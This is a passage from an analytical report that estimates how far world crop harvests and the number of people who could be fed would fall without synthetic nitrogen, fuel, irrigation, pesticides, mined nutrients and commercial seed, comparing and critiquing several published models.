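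The next table gives solutions to the published equations for both ways of feeding animals. The last column matches the paper's results of about 5, 7.4 and 13.9 billion. Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui did not publish the figures in the middle column.

| Conditions without synthetic nitrogen | Animals eat 57% of crop nitrogen, as in 2013 (billion people fed) | Animals eat no crops (billion people fed) |
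|---|---|---|
| Today's efficiency, no new nitrogen sources | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| Today's efficiency, more legumes and recycling | 4.8 | 7.4 |
| High efficiency, no new nitrogen sources | 6.8 | 9.2 |
| High efficiency, more legumes and recycling | 9.8 | 13.9 |

The top row is the most relevant to an unplanned withdrawal, but it slightly overstates how efficiently livestock turn feed into food. The model assumes that animals turn 11.2% of the nitrogen in their feed into food. At the 2013 level of 8.6%, the top row falls to 3.2 and 5.1 billion. All the figures also assume that trade moves food wherever people need it.

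The crop estimate in the top row may be too pessimistic, since farmers tend to waste less nitrogen when it is scarce. Rundgren writes that most traditional farming lost very little. But in the model, nitrogen efficiency in 1961 was 45%, about the same as now, although farmers then used less than a sixth as much fertilizer per hectare. Neither piece of evidence is strong, and the 1961 figure relies on rough estimates of fixation and manure. Today's efficiency is a cautious assumption for the first several years.

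A fully vegan diet would lower the model's maximum population from about 20 billion to 17.4 billion with synthetic nitrogen, because more than 70% of the farmland is grassland, which can feed people only through animals. Without synthetic nitrogen, and with high efficiency, the maximum falls much further, from 13.9 to 6.6 billion, because cropland also loses the nitrogen that farmers bring from grassland by collecting part of the animals' manure. Removing this transfer from the equations cuts the average crop yield from about 54 to 31 kg of nitrogen per hectare.

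*Sustainably feeding the world requires efficient nitrogen use* (2023), from the French agricultural research institute INRAE, therefore recommends livestock that live on grass and residues. Grain-fed meat lowers the total in every scenario, so the result does not justify it. The result depends on the assumption that nitrogen from ungrazed grassland never reaches the fields. Farmers could mow clover and compost it, though this would take a lot of labour or fuel.

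### Finding nitrogen elsewhere

A single global model can overlook local shortages. Pietro Barbieri and colleagues simulated how much nitrogen crops would need and receive as organic farming expanded from 20% to 100% of the world's cropland. INRAE's *Nitrogen* (2021) reports that, with present diets and livestock, many regions ran short of nitrogen and their yields fell sharply. In a fully organic world, food production fell by 36% in energy terms, though protein remained adequate, according to Resilience. That would leave enough food for about 5.3 billion of today's 8.3 billion people, close to the 5 billion in Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui's model. But their model counts only protein, and this result suggests that calories could run out first.

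Barbieri and colleagues found that organic farming could cover at least 60% of cropland and still meet food demand if several changes were combined. Farmers would keep fewer pigs and poultry and move grazing animals closer to crops. Average consumption would fall from 2,890 to 2,200 kcal a day, and people would waste half as much food. The remaining cropland would still use synthetic fertilizer. Resilience also reports a more hopeful conclusion from Morais and colleagues, that farming could become entirely organic with enough recycling and other measures.

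The best-known case for organic farming is *Organic agriculture and the global food supply* (Badgley, Moghtader and colleagues, 2007), which collected 293 comparisons of organic yields with those of other methods. Organic yields averaged 92% of conventional yields in developed countries and 180% of the yields from prevailing local methods in developing countries. Applying each average to its own group of countries gave an estimated food supply of 4,381 kcal per person per day. Applying the developed-country ratios everywhere gave 2,641 kcal, compared with an actual supply of 2,786 kcal in 2001.

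The lower figure is the stronger argument because it doesn't rely on the very high ratios from developing countries. It allows for 36% of grain being fed to animals, yet still exceeds the 2,200–2,500 kcal that an adult needs. To supply the nitrogen, Badgley and colleagues proposed planting legumes between food crops and ploughing them in. They calculated that these cover crops would provide an average of 103 kg per hectare, or 140 Mt a year, without displacing any food, compared with the 82 Mt of synthetic nitrogen farmers were using at the time. They cited a long-running trial in Pennsylvania in which legumes grown every third year were the only added source of nitrogen and grain yields matched those of conventional plots.

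The agronomist David Connor disputed both halves of this argument in *Organic agriculture cannot feed the world* (2008). He pointed out that the high ratios mostly come from comparing manured crops with crops that received little or no fertilizer. Badgley and colleagues' estimate of 4,381 kcal fails because they applied these ratios to the total harvests of developing countries, which used 70% of the world's fertilizer.

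It doesn't refute the 2,641 kcal estimate, but Connor had a separate argument against that estimate. Many of the organic plots received manure from elsewhere, so their yield figures don't account for the land that produced it. If every farm became organic, farms would compete for the same manure and yields would fall.

Cover crops face a similar limit. Farmers in Bangladesh already grow an average of 2.5 crops a year on the same land, and many fields elsewhere are too cold or dry for a second crop. Connor nevertheless worked out what would happen if cover crops supplied 100 kg of nitrogen to every hectare:

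1. After losses of 25%, crops take up 75 kg.
2. At 1.8% nitrogen, that supports about 4,170 kg of dry plant matter, of which 40%, or 1.7 tonnes, is grain.
3. Across 1,362 million hectares, after setting aside 10% for seed and storage losses, the harvest provides 500 kg of grain a year for each of 4.2 billion people.

If farmers had to give up a food crop every other year on half the cropland to grow a cover crop, the harvest would feed 3.1 billion people.

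These totals are too low as estimates of how many people could survive. They leave out nitrogen from manure, rain and existing legumes, and 500 kg of grain a year provides about 4,800 kcal a day, enough to feed some of the grain to animals. If people ate the grain directly, at today's average food supply of about 2,900 kcal a day, the same harvests would feed about 6.9 and 5.1 billion people. Much of the gap between Connor's totals and the world's population therefore comes from his assumption about diet. He has the better case on the supply of nitrogen.

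The Breakthrough Institute's *Fixing Nitrogen*, which argues for keeping synthetic fertilizer, supports him with estimates of the most each replacement could provide. Farmers could grow cover crops on at most 12% of cropland without giving up a possible cereal harvest. These crops could replace up to 38% of synthetic nitrogen, but only if they supplied more than 200 kg per hectare, about twice the average Badgley and colleagues used. Better manure handling could replace another 21%, and returning half the nutrients in sewage and food waste could replace 16%.

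Together, these measures would replace about three-quarters of synthetic nitrogen under very favourable assumptions. Rundgren notes that human waste contains about 40 Mt of nitrogen a year, more than a third of the amount in fertilizer, but most cities would have to rebuild their sewage systems to collect it.

### What happens in the years after a cut-off

Most of these replacements are slow. Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui assume eight-year rotations with legumes in two of the years. Farmers would first need enough clover and vetch seed, and many would have to move livestock closer to their fields. Badgley and colleagues wrote that their results were not forecasts of "instantaneous" production, and that yields usually fall after a farm becomes organic, then recover as the soil improves. Their estimate may be useful for planning a transition over decades, but it is little help in predicting the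 first harvests after a sudden stop.

Even organic farms rely on manure that contains synthetic nitrogen. In a French survey cited by The Breakthrough Institute, more than 80% of the nitrogen in the manure organic farms used came from synthetic fertilizer on conventional farms. If the supply of synthetic fertilizer stopped, feed harvests would shrink and manure would soon contain less nitrogen. Slaughtering pigs and poultry to save grain would reduce the nitrogen available from manure further. The slaughter would still be worthwhile in an emergency, because the grain feeds people immediately and the manure returns only part of its nitrogen to later crops.

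The soil's nitrogen supply would decline more gradually. The topsoil of a farmed field typically holds a few thousand kilograms of nitrogen per hectare in organic matter, and microbes release around 1–3% of it each year in forms that plants can use. A hectare with 4,000 kg that releases 2% a year provides 80 kg in the first year. If nothing replaced that nitrogen, the yearly release would fall to about 65 kg after ten years and 44 kg after thirty. In real fields, roots and stubble return some nitrogen, which slows the decline, but the most easily decomposed material disappears first, so the early losses are steeper.

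Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui hold soil nitrogen constant, so their results describe farming after this decline has ended. At today's efficiency and without new sources of nitrogen, the crop harvest would eventually contain about two-thirds less nitrogen than it did in 2013.

The first harvest without synthetic fertilizer would fall much less. If crops take up 35% of fertilizer nitrogen, fertilizer directly supplied 32% of the nitrogen in crops in Smil's budget, 38% in FAO's recent figures and 47% in Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui's data for 2013. Calories would fall less than nitrogen, because plants short of nitrogen produce grain with less protein. The 30–50% figure from long-running field trials is also probably too high for a first season. A reasonable estimate of the first-year loss is therefore 25–40% of crop calories, with one-third as the central figure. Sri Lanka's fertilizer ban is a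 partial test of this estimate.

### Choosing a first-year figure and a long-run figure

The right estimate depends on how long synthetic nitrogen has been cut off and how much of the livestock feed people eat themselves. The table applies to a world of 8.3 billion people that loses synthetic nitrogen, but no other industrial input, before the season when farmers fertilize.

| Time since the cut-off | Fall in harvest | People fed if animals eat the same share of crops | People fed if animals eat no crops |
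|---|---|---|---|
| First harvest | 25–40% of calories | 5.0–6.2 billion | Everyone |
| Several years or more, with no new nitrogen sources | About two-thirds of crop nitrogen | 3.5 billion | About 5 billion |
| A decade or more, with new rotations and recycling | About 55% of crop nitrogen | 4.8 billion | 7.4 billion |

The first-year estimate starts with a harvest loss of one-third and uses the formula to adjust for feed. Keeping the food supply at its present level would require people to eat about 70% of the crops that animals now eat. If everyone received 2,200 kcal a day and wasted nothing, about 20% would be enough.

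For a lasting cut-off, the appropriate estimate is 3.5 to 5 billion people if farmers lack the land, seed, fuel or time to build up other sources of nitrogen. If they have all four, 7.4 billion is appropriate. The 13.9 billion estimate applies to a planned transition in which the whole world also matches the efficiency of its best farming countries.

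## What fuel, irrigation, pesticides and mined nutrients add to a harvest

The nitrogen estimates assume that farmers keep their diesel, pumps, pesticides, mined nutrients and bought seed. Losing some of these would be worse than losing nitrogen. Without fuel, a large mechanised farm might harvest almost nothing. Losing powered irrigation would cut world crop output by very roughly 10–20%, and losing pesticides by perhaps 10–30%, mostly within a season or two. Phosphate and potash are as necessary as nitrogen, but many soils hold enough to last for years. These losses overlap, so adding them to the nitrogen loss would overstate the total.

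### Diesel and machinery

Diesel engines pull ploughs and seed drills, drive combine harvesters and carry grain off the field. Most of this work has to happen within a few weeks. Wheat or maize sown after the best date loses yield, about 1% for each day of delay by a common rule of thumb, and a ripe crop left standing sheds its grain or rots.

Fuel stocks could postpone the problem. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates that farming uses 111 Mt of oil equivalent in oil products a year and that the world's above-ground diesel stocks hold 147 Mt. These stocks would last farms about 16 months, but only if governments reserved nearly all the diesel for them and could deliver it.

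After that, a 500-hectare grain farm that now needs two or three people and about 40,000 litres of diesel a year would need animals and many more workers. The work rates below are rough assumptions for ox teams and hand tools at a yield of 5 tonnes per hectare.

| Task | Work rate | Total work | Time available | Needed at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ploughing | 0.4 ha a day per pair of oxen | 1,250 team-days | 25 days | 50 drivers, 100 oxen |
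| Harrowing and sowing | 2 ha a day per pair | 250 team-days | 10 days | 25 drivers, 50 oxen |
| Cutting with scythes, binding and stacking | 0.2 ha a day per worker | 2,500 worker-days | 15 days | about 170 workers |
| Threshing with flails | 200 kg a day per worker | 12,500 worker-days | 100 days | 125 workers |

The hundred oxen match the 5 hectares per animal that Moersdorf and colleagues used in their model. The researchers took 7.4 hectares as the usual capacity, which would mean 68 oxen here, but lowered it because modern cattle are not bred for work.

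If the farm found only 20 pairs, ploughing would take 62 days. The last field would be sown 37 days late, and at a loss of 1% for each day of delay, the whole farm would lose about 11% of its harvest. If sowing had to stop after 25 days, the farm would sow 200 hectares and lose 60% of its harvest. Harvesting is harder still, because it needs more than three times as many people as ploughing.

If each animal worked 5 to 7.4 hectares, the world's 1.5 billion hectares of cropland would need 200–300 million draft animals. The world had 1.44 billion cattle in 2014, far more than that, but few have ever pulled a plough, and many are calves or too far from the fields that would need them. Estimates from the late twentieth century put the number of working animals at 300–400 million, mainly in Asia and Africa, but tractors have since replaced many of them.

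The shortage of draft animals and workers would be worst where farms are most mechanised. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920, or one for every 5 or 6 hectares of harvested crops. The United States now has perhaps 7 million horses, most of them used for riding. At the example farm's ratio of one harvest worker to 3 hectares, the country would need about 40 million workers at harvest, but it has only two or three million farmers and farm labourers. Training an ox takes months, breeding and raising one takes years, and people would also have to make yokes, ploughs and scythes.

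Vegetable oil is a more promising substitute for large farms. A hectare of rapeseed gives about 1,200 litres of oil, so the example farm could grow its own fuel on 7 or 8% of its land. It would need an oil press and, for most modern engines, methanol to turn the oil into biodiesel. Spare parts and tyres would still have to come from factories.

### Irrigation

According to FAO's *The State of the World's Land and Water Resources* (2025), 22.5% of cropland has irrigation equipment, and this land produced 48% of the world's crops by value in 2022. That share overstates how much food depends on irrigation, because farmers use irrigated land for expensive crops such as fruit and vegetables. FAO also reports that irrigated yields are 76% higher than rainfed ones and that irrigated land carries 25% more crops a year, so an irrigated hectare produces 1.76 × 1.25 = 2.2 times as much as a rainfed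 one. On that basis, irrigated land supplies 39% of output by quantity.

Stopping irrigation would remove only part of that 39%, since some of the land gets enough rain for a crop. If every irrigated field fell to the average output of rainfed land, the world would lose 21% of its harvest. That assumption is too optimistic for Egypt or Pakistan, where many fields would produce nothing. The loss from stopping all irrigation therefore lies between 21% and 39%.

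Much irrigation needs no engine because canals bring river water downhill to the fields. About 40% of irrigated land uses groundwater, nearly all of it pumped, and farmers also pump from rivers and canals. If 40–60% of irrigated land depends on powered pumps, losing them would cut the world's harvest by about 8–23%. The upper half of that range seems more likely, since farmers tend to pay for pumping where rain is least reliable.

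If pumps stopped, irrigated crops would suffer within days or weeks, because soil stores little water. Muscle power could replace pumps only where water is close to the surface. A crop that needs 500 mm of irrigation takes 5,000 tonnes of water per hectare, and lifting that by 50 metres requires 680 kWh even with a perfectly efficient pump. A person can produce about 75 watts for eight hours, or 0.6 kWh a day, so one hectare would take more than 1,100 days of labour. From a depth of 5 metres, it would take about 110 days. Solar pumps need no fuel, and those already installed could run for years.

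### Pesticides

Oerke (2005), in *Crop losses to pests*, compared the share of a field's pest-free yield that weeds, insects and diseases destroy despite present protection with the share they would destroy without any. For wheat, the losses were about 50% without protection and 28% with it. For rice, they were 77% without protection and 37% with it.

A wheat field now gives 72% of its pest-free yield and would give 50% without protection, so the harvest would shrink by 30% (1 − 50/72), rather than by the 22-point difference between the two percentages. The rice harvest would shrink by 63%.

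These falls are larger than the effect of losing pesticides alone, because Oerke also assumes that nobody weeds the unprotected field. Weeds accounted for half of the potential loss across his crops (34%, against 18% for animal pests and 16% for diseases), and farmers can control weeds with hoes or machines. If they still did so, a loss of 10–30% seems a reasonable guess. Losses could approach Oerke's full figures on farms that also lose their diesel and have too few people to hoe.

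Later work confirms that pests still cause large losses in protected fields. *The global burden of pathogens and pests on food crops*, from the University of Twente, documented losses to 137 pests and diseases in five crops, with central estimates of about 21% for wheat and 30% for rice. The study left out weeds and did not estimate losses without protection, so its figures cannot replace Oerke's.

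Without pesticides, weeds would cut yields in the first season, while some insects and diseases would take longer to build up. Moersdorf and colleagues found no data on how much pesticide is in storage, so they assumed about a tenth of a year's use, by analogy with fertilizer. Farmers could weed, rotate crops and choose resistant varieties, though most of these measures require planning before the season starts.

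### Phosphate, potash and sulfur

Plants need phosphorus to make DNA and move energy within cells, and potassium to regulate their water. Both come from mines. *Phosphate Rock* (Jasinski 2026) reports that farmers worldwide applied 47.8 Mt of phosphate fertilizer in 2025, measured as phosphorus pentoxide, the trade's unit, and that phosphorus has no substitute in farming. Phosphate rock reserves equal about 290 years of mining at the present rate, though more than two-thirds of them are in Morocco. *Potash* (USGS 2026) puts potash use in 2025 at 41.6 Mt, measured as potassium oxide.

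Unlike nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium don't escape into the air. Phosphate binds tightly to iron, aluminium and calcium in the soil, and clay particles hold potassium, so part of what farmers applied in past years is still there. National Geographic (2020) describes an English barley field where researchers stopped adding phosphorus and saw no effect on yield for eight years.

Most fields, unlike that one, have no surplus to draw on. *Managing the reduction of soil phosphorus* (2025), an analysis of 225 trials in 21 countries, found more phosphorus than crops need in 27% of the world's soils. Without fertilizer, those soils would take an average of 9 years in Asia and Oceania and 14 in Europe to fall to the best level for crops. *Drawdown of soil phosphorus by crop removal* (2025) found that the phosphorus measured by soil tests in 56 fields fell by 4.3–8.2% a year. If that rate held,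 it would halve in 8 to 16 years. Yields would drop sooner on soils that start with little, including much of Africa's farmland. Leaving straw on the field greatly slows the loss of potassium, because most of what a cereal crop takes up stays in the straw.

Phosphate fertilizer also depends on sulfur. The phosphate in mined rock is locked up with calcium and barely dissolves in water. Sulfuric acid pulls the calcium out as gypsum and leaves phosphoric acid:

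Ca₅(PO₄)₃F + 5H₂SO₄ + 10H₂O → 3H₃PO₄ + 5CaSO₄·2H₂O + HF

Factories then combine the phosphoric acid with ammonia to make diammonium or monoammonium phosphate, so the main phosphate fertilizers also need the Haber-Bosch process. Making 10 tonnes of either takes 4 tonnes of sulfur, according to the producer Mosaic, quoted in S&P Global's *High sulfur prices squeeze fertilizer margins, spur production cutbacks* (2026). If all the world's phosphate fertilizer were diammonium phosphate, making it would take about 42 Mt of sulfur, half the world output of 84 Mt given in Saloum's *Sulfur* (2026). Most of that output is a by-product of oil refining and gas processing, and would largely end if those industries stopped.

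When the Strait of Hormuz closed, the resulting sulfur shortage quickly affected phosphate producers. Mosaic's sulfur cost rose from around $100 a tonne to more than $1,200. Within three months the company was cutting output in the United States and preparing to halt two Brazilian mines. *Mosaic layoffs hit 199 at South Fort Meade* (Clarksen, 2026) reports that in October the company announced it would idle its South Fort Meade site in Florida for more than six months. Sulfur costs were still hurting the Canadian producer Nutrien in November, according to *Nutrien sees strong potash demand, weakness in pricey nitrogen fertilizer* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

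IFDC's *Fertilizer Crisis Response Bulletin #35* (2026), written with an industry association, recommends that factories save acid by treating phosphate rock with less of it than usual, or by blending finished fertilizer with untreated rock. IFDC found that both kinds of product can work about as well as conventional fertilizer on suitable soils. Making them still requires sulfur, but less of it.

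### Commercial seed

Breeders make hybrid maize by crossing two weak inbred lines. The seed from the cross grows into uniform, vigorous plants, but their offspring inherit a reshuffled mix of genes and lose about half of the extra vigour. If the inbred lines yield 4 tonnes per hectare and the hybrid 10, a farmer who replants grain from the hybrid crop can expect about 7 tonnes, a loss of 30%. Maize growers in rich countries and China therefore buy new seed every year, as do many Chinese rice growers. Most wheat and soybean plants pollinate themselves and breed true, so farmers can save their seed, although patents or contracts sometimes forbid it.

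If seed sales stopped, maize yields would fall from the first sowing after stocks ran out. Farmers would replant hybrid grain as a stopgap while they multiplied older, open-pollinated varieties, which keep their yield from year to year. A hectare takes about 20 kg of seed and might return 3 tonnes, enough to sow 150 hectares. Starting from 1,000 hectares, farmers could grow more than enough seed for the world's 200 million hectares of maize in three seasons, if they could distribute it and ate none of it.

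### Why the losses cannot be added together

Nitrogen, water and phosphorus largely follow the law of the minimum, an agronomic rule that the scarcest input limits the yield and adding more of the others does little good. Suppose a hypothetical wheat field yields 8 tonnes per hectare with every input.

| Input missing | Yield (tonnes per hectare) | Loss (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 4 | 4 |
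| Irrigation | 5 | 3 |
| Phosphate, after many years | 6 | 2 |
| Pesticides | 6 | 2 |

The separate losses add up to 11 tonnes from an 8-tonne crop, which is impossible. If nitrogen, irrigation and phosphate all fail, the law of the minimum gives a harvest of 4 tonnes, because plants already short of nitrogen cannot use the extra water or phosphate. Pests take a share of whatever grows, so losing a quarter of the 4 tonnes to them leaves 3, for a total loss of 5 tonnes, or 63%.

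Fuel affects the area farmed. If the farmer can sow only half of the field, the average falls again, to 1.5 tonnes per hectare.

The amount of food that "depends on" an input therefore varies with which other inputs the farmer has. Irrigation adds 3 tonnes to the harvest on this field when nitrogen is plentiful and nothing when nitrogen is missing. The claims that nitrogen feeds half of humanity and that irrigation supplies 40% of the world's food can both be true, because the two figures include much of the same grain.

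The law of the minimum is a simplification that probably understates combined losses, because plants short of phosphorus grow poor roots and take up less nitrogen and water. The opposite extreme assumes that each missing input removes its full percentage of the yield the others leave. That would reduce the 8 tonnes to 1.4 even with the whole field sown, compared with 3 under the law of the minimum. Real fields should fall somewhere between, and the next section covers a statistical model of all inputs failing together that narrows the range.

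Overlap also slows recovery. If the farmer with 3 tonnes gets nitrogen back but still has no irrigation, phosphate or pesticides, the yield rises to only 3.75 tonnes.

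## Estimating harvests when all industrial inputs stop

If every industrial input stopped, yields of the main crops would fall by about 30% in the first year and 45% once stocks ran out, according to the most detailed global model. Those figures are per hectare of land that farmers could still work. Including the land they couldn't sow or harvest without machines, later harvests would probably be about 60% smaller than today's (plausible range 45–70%).

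### How the model works

Moersdorf and colleagues modelled a worldwide failure of electricity grids, which a solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, a cyber attack or an extreme pandemic might cause. They divided the world into map cells about 10 km across at the equator and measured how yields differ between places that use many inputs and places that use few. From those differences they predicted what each cell would yield without the inputs. They covered maize, rice, soybean and wheat, which supply 57% of the calories people eat.

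For each crop they fitted a regression, an equation that relates yield to several predictors at once:

ln(expected yield) = b₀ + b₁ × nitrogen + b₂ × pesticides + b₃ × irrigation + b₄ × machinery + climate and soil terms

The nitrogen figure is the total nitrogen per hectare from fertilizer and manure, the pesticide figure is the combined weight of 20 substances, and the irrigation figure is the irrigated share of cropland. Machinery is coded as 1 if farmers use it and 0 if not. No world map shows where farmers use machines, so the researchers inferred this from a map of tillage methods. The climate and soil terms account for temperature, the length of the growing season and the quality of the land.

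Because the equation predicts the logarithm of yield, each input multiplies the yield by some factor. Going from the highest nitrogen rate in the data to zero cuts the predicted wheat yield by 45%, and doing the same with pesticides cuts it by 39%. A wheat field at both maximums would keep 0.55 × 0.61 = 34% of its yield without either. Most fields use far less and would lose less. One that receives a third of the maximum nitrogen would lose 18% of its yield without it, since the cube root of 0.55 is 0.82.

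The input with the largest effect is irrigation for maize (40%) and machinery for soybean (36%). Nitrogen fertilizer has no significant effect on soybean, which gets nitrogen from bacteria. The article gives nitrogen fertilizer's effect on rice as 45% in one sentence and 18% in another, and the lower figure is probably for maize.

### What the researchers assumed would run out

The model separates the first year, when farmers use up stocks, from the years that follow.

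| Input | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen fertilizer | 12% of normal use | None |
| Pesticides | About a tenth of normal use | None |
| Machinery | Normal use | None |
| Powered irrigation | None | None |
| Manure | From draft cattle only | From draft cattle only |

The 12% comes from an FAO projection for 2020, in which world nitrogen supply was 14.5 Mt more than the 118.8 Mt that crops would receive. Moersdorf and colleagues treated this surplus as leftover stock, but it isn't a count of the nitrogen in warehouses.

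They assumed machinery would run for a year because their figure for diesel stocks exceeds what farms use annually. That figure comes from *Feeding Everyone if the Sun is Obscured and Industry is Disabled* (Denkenberger, Cole and colleagues, 2017), which multiplied the capacity of American storage tanks by five. The paper notes that the tanks would not all be full, but its figure also leaves out fuel in pipelines, trucks and filling stations. If the true stock were half as large, it would last farms about eight months instead of 16.

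For manure, the researchers assumed that people would slaughter all livestock except one draft animal for every 5 hectares. Each animal excretes about 40 kg of nitrogen a year, or 8 kg per hectare. A hectare that now gets 100 kg of fertilizer nitrogen would receive about 20 kg from all sources in the first year and 8 kg a year after that.

### Predicted losses by crop and region

| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years | Pseudo R-squared |
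|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 30% | 48% | 0.47 |
| Rice | 32% | 35% | 0.40 |
| Soybean | 15% | 42% | 0.32 |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% | 0.36 |

Weighting the crops by the calories in recent harvests gives a combined loss of about 30% in the first year and 45% later.

The last column shows how much better the equation predicts yields than a single average does, in cells the researchers set aside for testing. Zero means no better. The researchers call the fit good, citing the economist Daniel McFadden's rule that 0.2–0.4 is excellent. McFadden proposed that rule for models of how people choose between options such as car and bus, so meeting it is weak evidence that the equation predicts crop yields well.

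Most of the decline after the first year comes from losing machinery, because nearly all the fertilizer, pesticide and pumped water is already gone by then. This is clearest for soybean, whose remaining yield falls by another 32%, close to the 36% effect of machinery in the equation.

Africa loses about 26% in both periods and Asia about 32%. Europe and South America lose about 25% in the first period and 44% in the second, and North America and Oceania about 30% and 48%. In parts of Central Europe the loss reaches 75%. The hypothetical wheat field in the previous section had every input and lost 63–82%, so it is closer to these hardest-hit regions than to the average field, which has fewer inputs to lose.

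### Which errors make the losses too high or too low

The model compares different places, whereas withdrawing inputs changes the same field over time. Places that use little nitrogen today have mostly done so for decades, and their soils hold little in reserve. A field that loses its fertilizer this year still has nitrogen left from earlier years, so the model probably overstates how much the lack of nitrogen fertilizer contributes to the first-year loss.

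Tian, Cao and colleagues, in *Resistance and Recovery of Crop Productivity From Contrasted Soil Fertility*, measured the effect directly near Beijing. They stopped applying nitrogen to part of each plot in a 15-year trial and compared it with the part that still received its usual dose. On heavily fertilized soil, the first wheat crop produced 13% less grain and the first maize crop 26% less. The median of 161 results they collected from other studies also implies a loss of about 13%. The earlier estimate of a 25–40% loss in the first harvest without synthetic nitrogen may therefore be too high for heavily fertilized land.

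The reserve didn't last, at least for wheat. By the third year, wheat yielded 57% less even on plots that had previously received manure and straw, where yields had held up best. Maize on the same plots yielded only 11% less.

Moersdorf and colleagues also overstated the loss by comparing each cell's predicted yield after the catastrophe with its actual yield around 2010, and counting any predicted gain as zero. Suppose two one-hectare fields use the same inputs, and the equation predicts 5 tonnes from each before the catastrophe and 3 tonnes after, a loss of 40%. If the fields actually yield 8 and 2 tonnes, the first falls to 3 and the second appears to rise to 3. Counting that rise as zero keeps the second field at 2, so the total falls from 10 tonnes to 5, a loss of 50%. This method also exaggerates the difference in losses between high-yielding and low-yielding regions.

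The shape of the equation, by contrast, makes the estimated losses too small, above all in later years and in regions such as Africa. In real fields, each extra kilogram of nitrogen usually adds less yield than the one before. An equation for the logarithm of yield curves the other way, so it tends to predict too much grain where there is no fertilizer. Moersdorf and colleagues acknowledge that their lowest predictions are higher than the lowest yields farmers get.

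The result for rice is also too optimistic. According to the equation, rice yields would *rise* by more than 10% without pesticides, which the researchers attribute to possible problems with the data. Removing that gain would raise the later loss from 35% to as much as 41% on the most heavily sprayed fields, and pest damage would raise it further.

Leaving out phosphorus matters less at first. Farmers usually apply it with nitrogen, so the researchers used nitrogen to represent both. The equation therefore subtracts some of phosphorus's benefit immediately, although many soils would keep supplying phosphorus for years. But most soils have no surplus, so the equation could underestimate losses once their phosphorus runs down.

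The missing data on crop varieties could bias the result either way. Farmers who buy fertilizer also tend to have better seed, training and credit, and the equation attributes some of the yield from these to fertilizer and machines. This overstates the loss, because farmers would keep their skills and many could save their seed. But modern varieties suit well-fertilized fields, and maize growers couldn't replace their hybrid seed. Moersdorf and colleagues expect the omission to make them underestimate losses overall, which seems right for maize but less certain for wheat and soybean.

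The model's assumptions about transport and equipment are clearly optimistic. It assumes that fuel and fertilizer still reach farms in the first year, and that farmers later find enough hand tools and working animals. It also predicts only the yield per hectare and assumes that farmers keep working every hectare.

For the later years, the errors that understate losses probably outweigh those that overstate them. Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui's equations imply that losing synthetic nitrogen alone would eventually cut the nitrogen in crops by about two-thirds. Calories would fall by less, but a 45% loss still looks low when machines, pumps and pesticides are gone too.

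### Other estimates of yields without industry

Ahvo, Heino and colleagues (2023), in *Agricultural input shocks affect crop yields more in the high-yielding areas*, also compared map cells, but used a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees (here 1,000). Each tree sorts cells by their characteristics. They divided the land growing each of 12 crops into 25 climate groups, so that a field in Finland, for example, was compared with fields in parts of Canada or Russia with a similar climate. They then simulated cutting fertilizer, machinery and pesticides by 25, 50 or 75%.

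Halving all these inputs lowered world production of maize by about 26% and wheat by about 20%. A 75% cut lowered maize production by nearly 40%. Halving inputs reduced German wheat production by 48% and Argentine maize production by 47%, but Australian wheat production by only 1%. Like Moersdorf and colleagues, Ahvo and colleagues found the largest losses mainly in places with high yields.

This method avoids one of the biases described above because it compares one set of predictions with another and counts gains as well as losses. But the estimates are based on continued irrigation and data from around 2000, so the percentages should be lower than those for a total stop today.

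The two studies differ on which inputs matter most. Ahvo and colleagues attributed most of the loss to the lack of fertilizer and found that pesticides had little effect on most crops, but in the other model pesticides were among the strongest influences on wheat. Farmers who use a lot of one input usually use a lot of the others, so the effects of each input are hard to separate. The estimates of combined losses are therefore more reliable than the shares assigned to each input.

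The random forest cannot easily show what happens to yields when all inputs are zero. It predicts by averaging yields that farmers somewhere already achieve, so its predictions can't fall below the lowest yields in the data. The method would therefore have produced substantial yields in any case when Ahvo and colleagues ran a check with all inputs at zero, but they took those yields as a sign that the model was robust.

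Its results for wheat also look odd. Cutting inputs by a quarter lowered production by 15%, but cutting them by half lowered it by only 20%. Fertilizer normally has diminishing returns, so the first quarter cut should lower production less than the second. Part of the predicted loss may come from comparing exceptionally good farmland with more ordinary land.

Earlier estimates used historical yields instead. In *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues assumed that yields would return to their preindustrial level, about 60% below today's. They based this on Japanese rice yields in 1870, which were about 40% below the world average in 2000, and American wheat yields in 1860, which were about 70% below it. Denkenberger and colleagues used the same assumption in their 2017 paper and reduced yields further for a world with less sunlight.

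Two countries are weak evidence for a global figure. American farmers in 1860 had plenty of land and little reason to get the most from each hectare, whereas Japanese farmers worked small, irrigated fields intensively. Cole and colleagues suggested that yields without industrial inputs might be higher now than in these historical cases, because farmers understand plant nutrition and pest control better and there are more cattle per hectare. They also gave reasons why yields might be lower, such as shortages of tools and of people used to farm labour, but expected most of these problems to be short-lived. A 60% fall is a reasonable pessimistic figure for land that farmers can still work, but the total harvest could fall further.

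Newer work has built on the 2023 yield model without replacing it. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) applies the yield model's later-year losses to a model of food trade and finds that most countries would lose 25–50% of their imports. The trade model cuts each country's exports by the same percentage as its yields. Governments facing shortages would probably restrict exports further, so trade could fall much more.

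Many of these researchers belong to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters. The studies by Moersdorf, Cole, Denkenberger, Jehn and their colleagues share authors and some assumptions, so only the work by Ahvo and colleagues is an independent check.

### Allowing for land that farmers can't work

The size of the harvest depends on two quantities:

harvest compared with today = yield per hectare compared with today × share of cropland that farmers still sow and harvest

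None of the yield estimates accounts for how much land could still be cultivated. In *Cropland expansion in a nuclear winter with loss of industry*, Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues (2025) give a rough figure. They estimated that draft animals could cultivate just over 700 million hectares of existing cropland, slightly less than half the world's total. Their scenario combines the loss of industry with a severe nuclear winter, and the cold probably also limits the area, so the share should be higher in a normal climate. Working animals also ate a quarter of the wheat in their model. They would need less grain with normal supplies of grass and straw, but probably still some.

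| Fall in yield per hectare | Harvest if farmers work all cropland | Three-quarters of cropland | Half of cropland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (first year, with stocks) | 70% | 53% | 35% |
| 45% (later years, Moersdorf and colleagues) | 55% | 41% | 28% |
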